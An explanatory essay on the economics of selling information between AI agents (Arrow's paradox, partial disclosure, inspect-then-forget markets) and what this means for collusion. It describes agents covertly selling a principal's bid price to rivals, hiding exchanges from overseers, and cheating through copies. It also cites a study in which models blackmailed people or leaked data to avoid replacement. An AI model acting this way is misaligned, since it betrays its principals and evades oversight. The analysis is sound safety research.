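# How AI agents could exchange valuable information and what that means for collusion

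## Why is information hard to sell, and why does that matter for AI agents?

Information is hard to sell because a buyer cannot judge it without seeing it, and need not pay for it afterwards. Economists call this the disclosure paradox, or Arrow's information paradox. Remedies such as patents, confidentiality agreements and reputation partly solve the problem, but they suit AI agents (programs that carry out tasks and make deals on someone's behalf) rather badly. Unlike a human buyer, however, an agent may be able to look at a secret and then provably forget it.

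Suppose a small chemicals company uses an AI agent to plan its experiments, and the agent finds a cheaper way to make a common solvent. The company is the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. With its one small plant, the company could earn $320,000 from the method. A large manufacturer, which also has an agent, could earn $800,000 from it, and would undercut the small company if it learned how the method works. Both companies would gain from a sale at any price between those two figures. But the buyer's agent has no reason to believe the method is valuable just because the seller's agent says so, and if the seller's agent explains the method to prove it, the buyer can use it without paying.

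Agents already negotiate with each other. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) describes about seventy people who authorized agents running on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to bargain for them. It also warns that extra information can help agents identify better opportunities without getting them better deals.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, concluded that competitive markets would not put enough money into research. Part of his reason was a "fundamental paradox" facing the buyer, who cannot tell what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. Richard Nelson had published a related argument in 1959. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, a paper on selling inventions through AI agents, credit Nelson with the investor's version of the problem, in which an innovator pays heavily to develop an idea and then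 cannot attract funding without revealing it.

Neither Arrow nor Nelson thought that the answer was simply to make all information saleable. Arrow pointed out that once information exists and costs nothing to transmit, the efficient thing is to give it to everyone, but then nobody has a reason to produce it. Nelson was more worried about ownership. In *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”* (2006), he recalled having assumed that nobody could patent basic scientific findings, and having argued that such patents would be bad for progress anyway. He admitted that he had been wrong about the law, but he still thought the patents were bad for progress.

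### Four ways for a sale to fail

The paradox bundles together several problems, and a mechanism that solves one of them may leave the others untouched.

The buyer's first problem is judging quality. Arrow expected buyers who could not inspect a particular item to value it at the average for its kind. *Conditional Recall* (2025) adds that if buyers pay the average price, sellers of high-value information get a poor deal and leave the market. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the textbook example of a used car. The buyer cannot rely on the seller's word about the car's condition, and so may not buy even a good one.

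How bad this gets depends on how much of a secret's value its owner can earn without selling it. Suppose secrets range evenly in value from nothing to $1 million, and owners can earn 80% of that value themselves. A buyer who offers the average, $500,000, will attract only owners whose secrets are worth less than $625,000, and those secrets average about $312,000. If the buyer lowers the offer to match, the owners of the best remaining secrets leave too, and this repeats until the offer falls to zero. But if owners can earn only 40% themselves, even the owner of the best secret will accept $500,000, and blind purchase works. That assumes the buyer knows the range of values on offer, a strong assumption when a program can generate thousands of plausible but worthless "secrets".

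The seller's problem is expropriation, which means using information that someone disclosed during a negotiation without paying for it. Stephenson and colleagues illustrate it with John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer let sailors find their longitude. Once he had unveiled the device to claim a public reward, he couldn't threaten to take the design back when officials kept changing the conditions for payment. By their account, it took forty years and the intervention of George III before he got his money.

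A third difficulty is that information is easy to copy, which remains a problem even if the buyer is honest and pays. Arrow observed that a single buyer can destroy the seller's monopoly by reproducing the information at little or no cost. Information also leaks when it is used, because a product tends to reveal something about how it was made, and when employees change jobs. Software agents add another route, because AI systems are easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues note, and copying an agent that has stored a secret also copies the secret.

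Then there is resale, which turns every customer into a competitor. Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun (2020), in *Reselling Information*, deliberately set the quality problem aside and asked what a seller could charge if everyone knew what the information was worth. In their simplest example, one seller faces two buyers, each of whom values the information at 1, and each pair that meets splits the gain from trading evenly. If buyers cannot resell, the seller gets 1/2 from each. If they can, then after the first sale two parties hold the information and compete for the remaining buyer. The price in that second sale is

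p = (1 − 2γ) / (2 − 3γ),

where γ is the chance, discounted for delay, that a particular one of a trader's two possible partners is the next to come along. As meetings become more frequent, γ approaches 1/2 and the price approaches zero. Each buyer would therefore rather go second, and if everyone expects every meeting to end in a trade, the first price collapses as well.

The seller can do a little better by refusing to deal with one buyer until the other has paid 1/2. But Ali and colleagues find that the seller earns a significant amount from at most one buyer in all the Markovian equilibria they study, where behaviour does not depend on details of past play. They also find that the seller can avoid this limit by first selling worthless tokens to all buyers but one, and releasing the information only afterwards. Buyers will pay for a token because the one buyer without a token has to pay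 full price for the information, while the others can get it later for almost nothing. The seller then earns roughly as much as if resale were forbidden, without needing a contract.

An AI agent that can inspect information and then forget it if it doesn't buy helps the buyer judge what the information is worth and helps protect the seller from having it taken without payment. But an agent that pays and keeps the information can still copy it or resell it.

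### What the seller loses by speaking

Stephenson and colleagues give a small model of the expropriation problem that fits the solvent case. In the model, ω is the secret's value to the buyer, and α is the share of that value the owner can earn alone. For the solvent, ω is $0.8 million and α is 0.4. The owner chooses how much of the secret to disclose, from nothing up to the full $0.8 million worth. The buyer then either pays a price P or takes the disclosed part without paying. Not paying always leaves the buyer better off by P, so the buyer takes the disclosed part and pays nothing.

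Knowing this, an owner who discloses an amount d can expect to earn only 0.4 × (0.8 − d), from the part still secret. This falls as d rises, so the owner does best by disclosing nothing (d = 0).

| What happens | Owner earns | Buyer gains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner discloses nothing | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Owner discloses half, buyer takes it | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Owner discloses everything, buyer takes it | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
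| A sale goes through, with the gain split evenly | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.80 |

The owner stays silent and earns 0.32, and 0.48 of possible value is lost. Theft would produce the same total value as a sale. This again illustrates Arrow's point about existing information, but a company that expects theft has less reason to pay for the next round of experiments.

The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the buyer will not invest without seeing some of the information, but a buyer who knew the odds might reasonably do so, as the 40% example above showed. The second is that the owner can earn nothing from the disclosed part once the buyer has taken it. This is realistic for the solvent, where the manufacturer will undercut the smaller company, and for a tip about a share price. It overstates the loss when both sides can use the same information without interfering with each other. Even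 then, there is no market, because the owner receives no payment.

There is some evidence that real inventors behave like the owner in the model. Stephenson and colleagues cite a 2009 study of 1,600 start-ups seeking funding, in which Dushnitsky and Shaver found that many relationships with investors never form because the entrepreneur fears imitation.

### Patents, contracts and reputation

A patent addresses the paradox by giving an inventor a legal right to control the use of an invention, so the inventor can describe it to anyone. Arrow accepted that this would solve the problem if the right were complete, but doubted that it ever could be. He asked whether an inventor who learns that one metal resists high heat and then tests related metals should pay for the hint. Patent law that required payment for every such use, he wrote, would be "unimaginably complex". Levin, Klevorick and colleagues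 report in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* that competitors can circumvent many patents, and that others protect little because their owners must meet strict standards of proof on validity or infringement.

The solvent method is also harder to patent because an AI agent found it. The US patent office's *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) treats AI systems as tools and accepts only natural persons as inventors. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, by Singh, Sareen and Joshi, describes the same requirement in the European Union and India. A human who contributed enough to the idea can still get a patent, but if nobody did, the patent is legally uncertain. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a news report on advice from the law firm Nixon Peabody, explains that the office's guidance does not bind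 the courts and that a single claim without a human inventor might invalidate a whole patent. The suggested fallback is to keep the technology as a trade secret, but then the owner faces the disclosure paradox again. Much of what agents might sell, such as a customer list or the size of tomorrow's bid, is not an invention and cannot be patented at all.

Non-disclosure agreements cover a wider range of information, but they are enforced only after a breach, when the injured party has to discover the misuse, gather evidence and prove harm in court. Stephenson and colleagues point out that this in principle requires monitoring every possible use of the disclosed information. Monitoring software agents is even harder, because a secret may influence thousands of quick decisions without appearing in any of them.

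Agents may have the legal capacity to make such agreements. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, has published a model law for countries to adopt, under which a contract does not fail merely because no human reviewed it. By default, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. So an agent with permission to negotiate could bind its company to secrecy. Under an optional exception, the other side may not rely on an action that the agent's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. An agent that buys a stolen secret from another agent would have trouble enforcing the deal under that rule, and would have to describe the deal to a judge to try.

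Reputation can deter people from stealing ideas without the need for a court. A consultant who steals a client's idea may lose other clients, so people will often tell a consultant things they would not tell a stranger. This depends on the consultant having one name and a long career. An AI agent's operator can replace it or run a fresh copy under another name, so a buyer has to work out whether a track record belongs to the copy, the underlying model or the company. For authorised agents, the company's name may be enough. An agent trading without permission cannot use that name or publicly list its satisfied customers. It could hire a trusted go-between, such as a lawyer, but *Conditional Recall* notes that if lawyers are scarce and the only source of credibility, they will capture much of the value of the trade.

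### Confidential trade and covert trade

So far the solvent agent has acted for its company, but it could also secretly act against it. Suppose it knows the price the company will bid for a supply contract next week, and offers that figure to a rival's agent in return for computing time or a future favour. As before, the rival's agent cannot tell whether the figure is real until it sees it, and by then it has no need to give anything in return.

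The company might never notice. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that agents in such systems hold information that is hard for the principal to observe, and may decide whether to share it. As evidence that models sometimes act on private information, it cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to behaviour such as blackmail or leaking sensitive information to competitors when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Human agents have a legal duty to keep their principals informed, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that the agent must show that it disclosed enough. The same paper suggests that this duty may not carry over easily to AI agents, because finding out what an AI agent "knows" is an unsolved scientific problem.

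The bid sale is objectionable because it is covert: the agents hide it from their overseers, meaning whoever is responsible for checking their conduct, such as a deployer, platform, auditor or regulator. The solvent negotiation would also be confidential, but both companies would have consented to it and an auditor could ask to see the records. If agents repeatedly made hidden exchanges like the bid sale, for payment or favours, they would have a covert information market.

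An exchange of information can harm other people even when both principals permit it. For example, two rival manufacturers might instruct their agents to swap next month's prices. This could harm customers, because shared information can help a cartel hold together. Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Their definition is deliberately broader than the usual one, which involves secretive cooperation at someone else's expense and, in the classic examples, a breach of some law or rule. It may be hard to attribute intent to simple trading programs, and existing law may not cover what AI systems do. The distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they don't, may also be less clear when agents communicate in ways unlike ours.

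The drawback of such a broad definition is that "unwanted" leaves open who has to object. A workable reading is that collusion is cooperation between agents that harms others and that their overseers don't want or the law forbids. The bid sale and the price swap both count as collusion under this reading, but the solvent sale does not, even if the formula is secret.

The disclosure paradox gets in the way of all three. It is to some extent an unintended safeguard against corrupt agents, because a buyer who has already seen stolen information may not pay for it. Covert traders have much less protection than honest ones, who can rely on contracts and courts. A technical substitute for trust, such as sealed hardware that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner, might therefore be worth more to covert traders, if they could use it undetected. If the paradox obstructs both useful and harmful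 trade, what happens to each when it weakens?

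## Can agents sell secrets with no court, escrow or special technology?

Sometimes they can, though usually for much less than the secret is worth. Economists have worked out several arrangements in which a buyer pays because it would be worse off if it didn't. Most of these need an enforceable contract or a relationship that both sides expect to last. An agent that secretly sells its principal's information has no contract it could enforce in court, and it may not be running next month.

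### Threatening to tell a rival

The boldest approach is to give the secret away. Suppose a manufacturing process would earn $10 million for one firm using it alone, but only $3 million each for two competing firms using it. The inventor explains the whole process to Firm A for free. Firm A can now see what the process is worth, which solves the quality problem, but it could refuse to pay. The inventor could then take the process to Firm B, which would cut Firm A's earnings from $10 million to $3 million.

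Firm A would therefore pay up to $7 million to keep Firm B from finding out, but it should be able to pay much less. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, review this "blackmail model", which they first published in 1994, and explain what makes the threat credible. Firm A should expect the inventor to deal with Firm B if Firm B offers more, but it has no economic reason to expect the inventor to tell Firm B out of spite. Firm B would offer at most about $3 million, its profit as one of two users, so Firm A needs to offer only slightly more than that. An inventor with almost no money can earn a good return this way, but one with a worthless idea gets nothing, because Firm A has already seen it.

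The model doesn't need patents, but it does need courts to enforce contracts that depend on profits. For example, Firm A might promise to pay the inventor only if it is still the sole user at the end of the year, so the inventor would lose the money by telling Firm B. Without contracts, the inventor's threat to tell Firm B is much weaker. Once Firm B knew the process, it would have no reason to pay, because there is no third firm for the inventor to tell. Firm A can foresee this, and it would also have to worry that the inventor would take its money and then make the same threat again.

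An operator could build an agent that automatically sends the process to Firm B if payment hasn't arrived by Friday. If Firm A could verify that the agent worked that way, the threat would no longer depend on what Firm B was willing to pay, and the price could rise towards $7 million. Otherwise, Firm A would have to rely on the agent's own claim about what it would do.

The threat works only for information that loses value when more people have it. A stolen bid price is a good example, since one rival that knows the price can undercut it by a dollar, while two rivals that know it will undercut each other. The threat works poorly for a better method of finding software bugs, because Firm A loses little if Firm B also has the method and so would pay little for silence.

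### Showing part of the secret

Sellers often reveal only part of a secret. They show a prototype at a trade fair without the documentation, or leave the difficult steps out of a pitch to investors. *The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) explains how revealing a part could convince a buyer that the hidden part is valuable.

In their model, two firms are trying to develop the same product. Without the seller's know-how, each has a chance α of succeeding, and success is worth Π to a firm only if the other firm fails. The know-how would raise a firm's chance to θ, and only the seller knows θ. The seller publicly discloses enough to raise both firms' chances to r, and the firms then bid for the rest.

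Disclosure isn't enough by itself, because a seller who has shown everything can pretend to have more. The seller also needs a bond, L, which it forfeits if the winning bidder doesn't end up as the only successful firm. In equilibrium the seller discloses

r = L/Π + (1 − L/(αΠ)) θ

and expects to earn (θ − α)L/α. Suppose success is worth $10 million, each firm has a 20% chance on its own, and the seller's know-how would raise this to 60%.

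| Seller's bond | Each firm's chance after the free disclosure | Seller's expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing | Almost 60% | Almost nothing |
| $0.5 million | 50% | $1 million |
| $1 million | 40% | $2 million |
| $2 million | 20% | $4 million |

With the $0.5 million bond, the seller receives $4.5 million under the winning contract if only the buyer succeeds, and loses the bond otherwise. The buyer has a 60% chance of success and its rival a 50% chance of failure, so the buyer alone succeeds 30% of the time. The seller's expected profit is therefore 0.3 × $4.5 million − 0.7 × $0.5 million, or $1 million.

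A seller whose know-how would raise a firm's chance only to 50% could bluff by disclosing all of it and receiving the same contract, with nothing left to hand over. But its buyer would succeed alone only 25% of the time, so the bluffer would expect $0.75 million, the same as it would have earned honestly. Without a bond, a contract worth $1 million to the honest seller would have to pay $3.33 million if the buyer succeeded alone and nothing otherwise. The bluffer would then expect $0.83 million, more than it would have earned honestly.

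A company can give its agent money for a bond. An agent trading covertly probably has no money of its own, and by this model it would have to give away nearly all its information to prove that it had any. As a partial remedy, Anton and Yao suggest that poor sellers whose knowledge has some legal protection could sell the protected part first, then use the proceeds as a bond when selling the rest. They find that every type of seller in their model earns more this way than by selling both parts together. That could help a company with a patent on one step of a process, but not someone selling stolen information. These contracts also depend on profits that a court could check.

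### Selling in instalments

*Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) considers a firm that might hire someone for a project but doesn't know whether she is competent. She can prove that she is, but the proof is itself the information she wants to sell. An earlier version (2009) rules out binding promises and any way of certifying the information without disclosing it. The seller's best plan can be to give away some of the evidence at the start and sell the rest a little at a time. She gets only part of its value this way, though she could get the maximum with a third party's help.

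Splitting the information into batches helps protect the seller. Suppose a customer list is worth $2 million to a buyer, and the seller offers it for $1 million in 1,000 equal batches. The seller sends a batch, the buyer pays $1,000, and the seller sends the next. A buyer who stops paying saves $1,000 but loses all the remaining batches, each worth $1,000 more than its price. The seller can lose at most one batch.

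The exchange can break down at the last batch, because the buyer then has no further batches to lose and may as well keep its money. A seller who expects this won't send the last batch, which makes the batch before it the last one. If both sides repeat this reasoning back to the first batch, they never start. Paying first doesn't fix this, because a seller who already has the final $1,000 gains nothing by sending the final batch.

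A little goodwill is enough to stop the unravelling. If the buyer thinks that staying on good terms with the seller is worth slightly more than $1,000, it will pay for the last batch, and therefore for all the earlier ones. Even ten instalments could work if the first costs $512,000 and each one after that costs half as much, down to $1,000 for the last. These add up to $1,023,000, and at every step the buyer's remaining gains plus its goodwill cover what it could save by cheating. But a seller who has misjudged the buyer's goodwill loses half the sale at the first step. People might accept that risk to avoid a thousand rounds of haggling, but software agents could get through those rounds quickly.

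Many secrets are harder to divide than a customer list. A chemical process may be useless until the buyer knows the final step, so the last instalment carries all the value. A bid price has the opposite problem, because telling a rival that the figure is between $4.1 million and $4.2 million already gives away most of the value.

### Swapping secrets and keeping a good name

Goodwill has to come from future dealings. Suppose two agents swap secrets every week. Receiving a secret is worth b, and giving one away costs c, which is less than b. This is a repeated prisoner's dilemma: in any single week each agent does better by taking without giving, but both are better off if both give. Suppose also that an agent stops trading for good once the other has cheated, and let δ be the value today of a dollar next week, allowing for the chance that the relationship ends first. Honest swapping is worth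 (b − c)/(1 − δ), and cheating is worth b once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if

δ ≥ c/b.

If b is 10 and c is 3, δ has to be at least 0.3, which is easy to meet. The condition is harder to meet when cheating takes time to discover. *Conditional Recall* notes that reputation requires accurate monitoring as well as patience. If a fake secret takes k weeks to discover, the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ c/b, so with a five-week delay δ has to be at least about 0.79. A fake bid price is discovered when the customer awards the contract, but a fake research lead may just look like bad luck.

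For an AI agent, δ depends heavily on how its operator runs it. If there is a 50% chance each week that the operator will shut the agent down for good, δ can't be more than 0.5, and the swap with the five-week delay fails. A reset that wipes the agent's memory causes a different problem, because an agent that can't remember who cheated it can't refuse to trade with them. Resets matter less if the agent works for its company's profits, since the company will still exist next year and can keep records. They may also matter less if an agent trading for its own ends expects its replacement to want the same things.

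If agents can change names freely, one that cheats can come back as a stranger. The usual answer is to offer strangers only small trades until they have proved themselves. In the weekly swap, an agent saves c each time it cheats, so this trial period deters cheating only if a newcomer loses more than c by going through it. Honest newcomers lose the same amount.

Copying allows a kind of fraud that is hard for a human trader to commit. Suppose an agent makes ten honest swaps a week under one name, with δ at 0.9. Its future swaps are worth 630 in the same units. If its operator runs enough copies to make a thousand swaps at once under that name, and all of them cheat before the news spreads, they save 3,000. The prospect of losing 630 is enough to deter cheating on ten swaps, but not on a thousand. A careful partner would want to know how many other deals the agent has open, which is hard to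 find out in any market and especially in a secret one.

### When buyers can resell

Ali and colleagues found that the price of information collapses once two parties hold it. This happens because a seller who waits for a better price may lose the sale to the other seller, while a buyer who waits loses only a little time.

The seller's loss from resale grows with the number of buyers. Suppose a hundred buyers each value a piece of information at $10,000, and buyer and seller split the gain evenly. The seller would earn $500,000 without resale, but at most about $5,000 with it, from the first sale. The seller adds to this loss because it can't promise not to sell cheaply later. *Conditional Recall* compares this to a monopolist whose customers delay buying because they expect it to cut its price.

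The seller can recover nearly the full $500,000 by selling worthless tokens before releasing the information. Each of the 99 token buyers pays about $5,000, and so does the one buyer left without a token. The seller has good reason to keep to this plan, because releasing the information early would destroy the demand for tokens. Ali and colleagues suggest that publicly announcing who has prepaid would work as well as tokens, or that the seller could instead split the information into pieces that are uninformative on their own.

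Agents could easily run such a scheme, but 99 buyers would pay before seeing the information. That is reasonable in the model, where everyone knows what the information is worth. When buyers don't know, a seller with nothing to sell could also collect prepayments, so solving the resale problem this way makes the original paradox worse. The seller also has to find all its buyers in advance, because latecomers pay almost nothing. And covert traders can't easily publish a list of who has paid.

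Resale is less of a worry when sharing information destroys its value. In the blackmail example, Firm A would lose $7 million if Firm B got the process and could charge Firm B at most $3 million for it, so Firm A will keep the process to itself. The price collapses most easily for information that everyone can use at once, such as the method for finding bugs. Threatening to tell a rival also achieves little with this kind of information.

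### Promises that depend on the other side's promises

Much of the difficulty so far arises because agents can't prove what they will do next, but programs might be able to if other programs can read them. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study players who each hand their decisions to a program. Each program can examine the others before deciding how to act and whether to reveal its owner's private information. In a sale, the seller's program would reveal the secret only to a program that is bound to pay if the secret is genuine.

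They illustrate the idea with two countries close to war over territory. Country 2 has a strong army, and Country 1 would offer a better settlement if it knew this. But inspectors checking the army would also discover a weak point that Country 1 could attack, so Country 2 keeps them out and the countries may fight. If Country 1 could bind itself not to exploit what the inspectors found, Country 2 could safely let them in.

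DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any feasible outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it could expect to be if the others punished it. These outcomes include every efficient one, so private information need not prevent any worthwhile deal. They also include deals at many different prices, and the agents still have to agree on one.

In the simplest version, a program cooperates only with the exact programs it expects, which is fragile. A more flexible version runs the other program to see what it would do. Since that program may be doing the same, each one cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, which stops the simulations from running forever. This leaves room for cheating, but a cheat can gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of it when ε is 1%.

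The assumptions are demanding. A player may stay silent but can't reveal something false, which is plausible for a chemical process that the buyer can test but less so for a claim about a rival's bid next week. The program a player shows must also be the one that runs, and it must control the money. *Conditional Recall* points out that commitments made through source code are hard to trust when others can't inspect all of the code or when its owner can change it afterwards. Neural networks are harder to inspect because a commitment may be buried in their parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that agents from different developers could read each other's commitments unless the developers had planned for it. They wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency their result requires.

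An agent might also give away its secret by showing its code. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy separate from its private information. Alternatively, the agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can read each other but can't act on the outside world. If a copy tries to send out something that another agent's program has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents. This would still need no court or mediator, but both sides would have to trust the box.

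## What changes when the buyer's agent can inspect information and then forget it?

An agent that forgets whatever it doesn't buy has a reason to pay, because if it refuses, it knows only about as much as it did before. AI agents can forget much more easily than people can, since a language model remembers a conversation only if someone stores it. Experiments suggest that agents make better purchases when they can read before buying. But a seller can still mislead an agent by leaving out context or manipulate it through the text it reads, and the agent's decision can reveal some of what it saw. The company that runs the agent can also keep a copy of what the agent forgets.

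### The Information Bazaar

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated market called the Information Bazaar, where agents buy and sell passages of text. A buyer's agent first posts a tender with a question and the most it can spend. Sellers' agents search their documents and reply with quotes, each of which includes a price and, unusually, the full text of the passage for sale.

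The buyer's software removes duplicates and narrows the quotes to three. A language model then reads those three passages, compares their prices and decides which, if any, to buy. The market pays the sellers of the passages the model buys and erases the others from the agent's memory. The agent can then ask follow-up questions based on what it bought, and it writes its final answer using only purchased passages.

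The market held 725 research papers about language models. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, wrote questions that passages from the papers would answer, and the researchers kept the best 110 questions. They tested the effect of inspection on 30 of them. For each question, they offered an agent the best passage, which had inspired the question, and two other relevant passages. The other two cost $10 each, while the price of the best passage ranged from nothing to $80. In one version the agent could read all three passages, and in the other it saw only the titles of the papers and sections.

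| Change when the agent could read first | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought only the best passage | +17.24% | +4.79% | +18.34% |
| Bought the best passage and others | +1.38% | +3.83% | −13.06% |
| Bought only other passages | −14.75% | −3.45% | −6.65% |
| Bought nothing | −6.90% | −6.71% | +3.63% |

When it could inspect passages before buying, GPT-4 mostly switched from the wrong passages to the right one. Much of Llama 2's improvement came from no longer buying extra passages alongside the right one, which saved money but didn't get it better information. GPT-3.5 changed much less. It also did poorly in another test, where it had to choose between two rewordings of the same passage. It chose sensibly only when the prompt told it to simulate a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who watched the budget.

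These models are now very old, 30 questions is a small sample, and nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Newer evidence shows what can go wrong without inspection. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) had agents choose among real tools for collecting data from Amazon, using only descriptions written by the sellers' agents, which were instructed to get their tools selected more often. When Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the descriptions, it claimed so many features the tools lacked that the buyers' success rate fell from 89% to about 30%, close to random choice. When four other models wrote them, the claims also grew, but buyers did about as well as before. Inspection is therefore most valuable when sellers exaggerate.

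Rahaman and colleagues also prove that inspection can't reduce the buyer's expected benefit, but their proof assumes that reading an item never makes it less appealing. In their own results, GPT-4 bought the weaker passages less often after reading them, which suggests the assumption is wrong. A simpler argument is that a sensible buyer can ignore anything unhelpful, so free inspection shouldn't hurt it on average. This holds only if the buyer understands what it reads and sellers don't change what they offer in response.

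The market controlled the buyers' agents and erased the passages they rejected, so the experiment didn't test whether a seller could trust a buyer to forget.

### How forgetting restores the sale

Suppose a manufacturer knows that one of four catalysts will work in its process, but not which, and has time to try only one. A seller knows which one works. Success is worth $1 million, so if all four are equally likely to work, a guess is worth $250,000.

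In game theory, an information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart when it has to act. Before the seller speaks, all four possibilities are in one information set. Once the seller names the catalyst, the set splits into four, and the manufacturer can choose correctly in each. If the manufacturer then refuses to pay and forgets the answer, the four sets merge again and it has to guess.

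| | Value if it refuses | Value if it pays price P |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer remembers | $1 million | $1 million − P |
| Buyer forgets unless it pays | $250,000 | $1 million − P |

A buyer that remembers will never pay. A buyer that forgets will pay up to $750,000, which is exactly what the information adds.

*Conditional Recall* formalizes this with a hypothetical pill that makes a player forget chosen events. The player can't recover the memory later but knows it took the pill. The other players also see it take the pill. The sale depends on this, because a seller who couldn't tell whether the buyer had forgotten would have no reason to reveal the information.

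The buyer also has to commit before it learns anything, since a manufacturer that has just heard the name of the right catalyst would rather not take the pill. In the paper's example, a spy sells a list of names to a foreign intelligence service. The service pays through an intermediary and holds the spy in custody while it checks the list. If the service wants the list, the spy keeps the money and goes free. Otherwise, the service gets its money back only after taking the pill.

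The service can also require the spy to take the pill, so that he can't sell the list to anyone else. This would help with the resale problem, at least on the seller's side. The requirement suits a spy better than a chemicals company, which normally wants to keep using its method and will have copies of it in other files and in its employees' heads.

### When a true fact misleads

Reading a piece of information doesn't tell a buyer what the seller left out. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its supplier will go bankrupt. Learning that the supplier missed a payment raises this to 40%, but learning that it withheld the money because of a dispute lowers it to 20%. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) uses these probabilities to illustrate the problem.

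The buyer in their example receives a logarithmic score, which rewards a forecaster for giving a high probability to whatever actually happens. If the true chance is q, the expected gain from changing a forecast from 0.1 to p is

q ln(p / 0.1) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p) / 0.9).

Suppose each 0.01 of this score is worth $1,000 to the buyer.

| What the seller shows | Buyer's forecast | What it seems to be worth | What it is worth given the context |
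|---|---|---|---|
| The fact alone | 0.4 | $31,000 | −$4,700 |
| The fact and its context | 0.2 | $4,400 | $4,400 |

A seller paid according to the buyer's valuation after inspection can earn about seven times as much by withholding the context. The buyer would then have paid up to $31,000 for a true fact that made its forecast worse.

A suspicious buyer might see through this. In the paper's example, the context could instead have been favourable to the seller, raising the forecast to 0.5. A seller with favourable context would show it, so a buyer that knew the seller had the context could infer from silence that it was unfavourable and settle on a forecast of 0.2. But buyers often don't know what other information a seller has.

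Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the inspecting agent return to the market for advice. While considering the missed payment, the agent could ask whether the fact is misleading, and another seller could offer to explain the dispute. Another agent could inspect that explanation before buying it, and the process could repeat down to a fixed depth. The agents make the deepest decision first, then work back up, forgetting any offers they reject.

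The buyer's decision depends on what the agent keeps after inspection. Suppose someone is choosing between raw beans, which are toxic, boiled beans, which are the best choice, and rice, which is less healthy than boiled beans. Sellers offer the facts that beans are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. To help the agent judge those offers, another seller points out that boiling removes the toxins. If the agent uses this advice only to decide which of the first two facts to buy and then discards it, the person will learn that beans are toxic but not that boiling makes them safe, and will choose rice. In the recommended version, called recursive inspection, the agent keeps everything it has bought until the final decision.

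The paper proves that recursive inspection is at least as good, on average, as any other procedure with the same number of levels and the same rule against using unpurchased advice. The comparison assumes a perfectly rational agent that knows the odds of each possible set of offers but hasn't yet seen any. The result doesn't guarantee the best decision given all the information on offer. In hindsight, the agent could always have saved money by making the same final choice without buying the advice that led to it.

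The proof also takes the sellers' offers as given, so it doesn't show that anyone will offer the missing context. Someone has to know about the dispute and expect to earn enough by mentioning it. A related scheme in the same paper, for rewarding AI models that supply useful information, has a similar weakness. In one example, a model could improve a decision by 1 unit by making a correct claim, but another model could easily raise a misleading objection that would take 100 units to answer. The first model therefore never makes the claim. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built a working server for recursive inspection, but they report no experiments on how well agents use it.

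### What a refusal gives away

Even if an agent forgets everything it read, its principal still learns whether it bought. Suppose a mining company thinks there is an even chance that a site contains lithium, and sends its agent to inspect a survey that would settle the question. The agent buys 90% of surveys that confirm the lithium and 30% of those that rule it out. By Bayes' rule, the chance of lithium is then

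- after a purchase: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75
- after a refusal: 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125

The company can read any survey that its agent buys, so the 0.75 matters mainly to outsiders, such as a rival that notices the payment. A refusal hurts the seller, because the company's estimate falls from 50% to 12.5% without the company paying anything, and it may well abandon the site.

The agent could avoid this leak by buying favorable and unfavorable surveys equally often. It might judge a survey by how many holes the surveyors drilled and how carefully they tested the samples, and ignore the result. That works for a survey because bad news is as useful as good news, but it works less well for an invention, where the result is most of what the buyer wants to know.

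A dishonest company could try to learn from its agent's refusals. It might tell the agent to refuse only if a rival's bid is above $4.5 million. If the bid is equally likely to be above or below that, half the time the agent refuses and the company learns this for free, and half the time the agent has to buy. The company could repeat this on the remaining range, and ten refusals in a row would narrow the bid to about a thousandth of the original range. But the chance of ten refusals in a row is also about one in a thousand, so this is a poor way to spy as long as the company must pay whenever its agent agrees to buy.

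A single refusal can still reveal most of a yes-or-no secret, such as whether the site has lithium, but very little of a long chemical recipe. Sellers could also charge for each look. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which shopping agents make small payments to unlock product information piece by piece, but it does not show how an agent should decide when to stop.

Much more can leak if the inspecting agent is free to write or browse while it remembers the secret. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of a small open model, told it to keep the PIN secret and asked it for lists of random numbers. They then checked how likely the model was to produce a given list if it had each of four PINs or none. From one list, they could identify the correct possibility 77.2% of the time, compared with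 20% by guessing.

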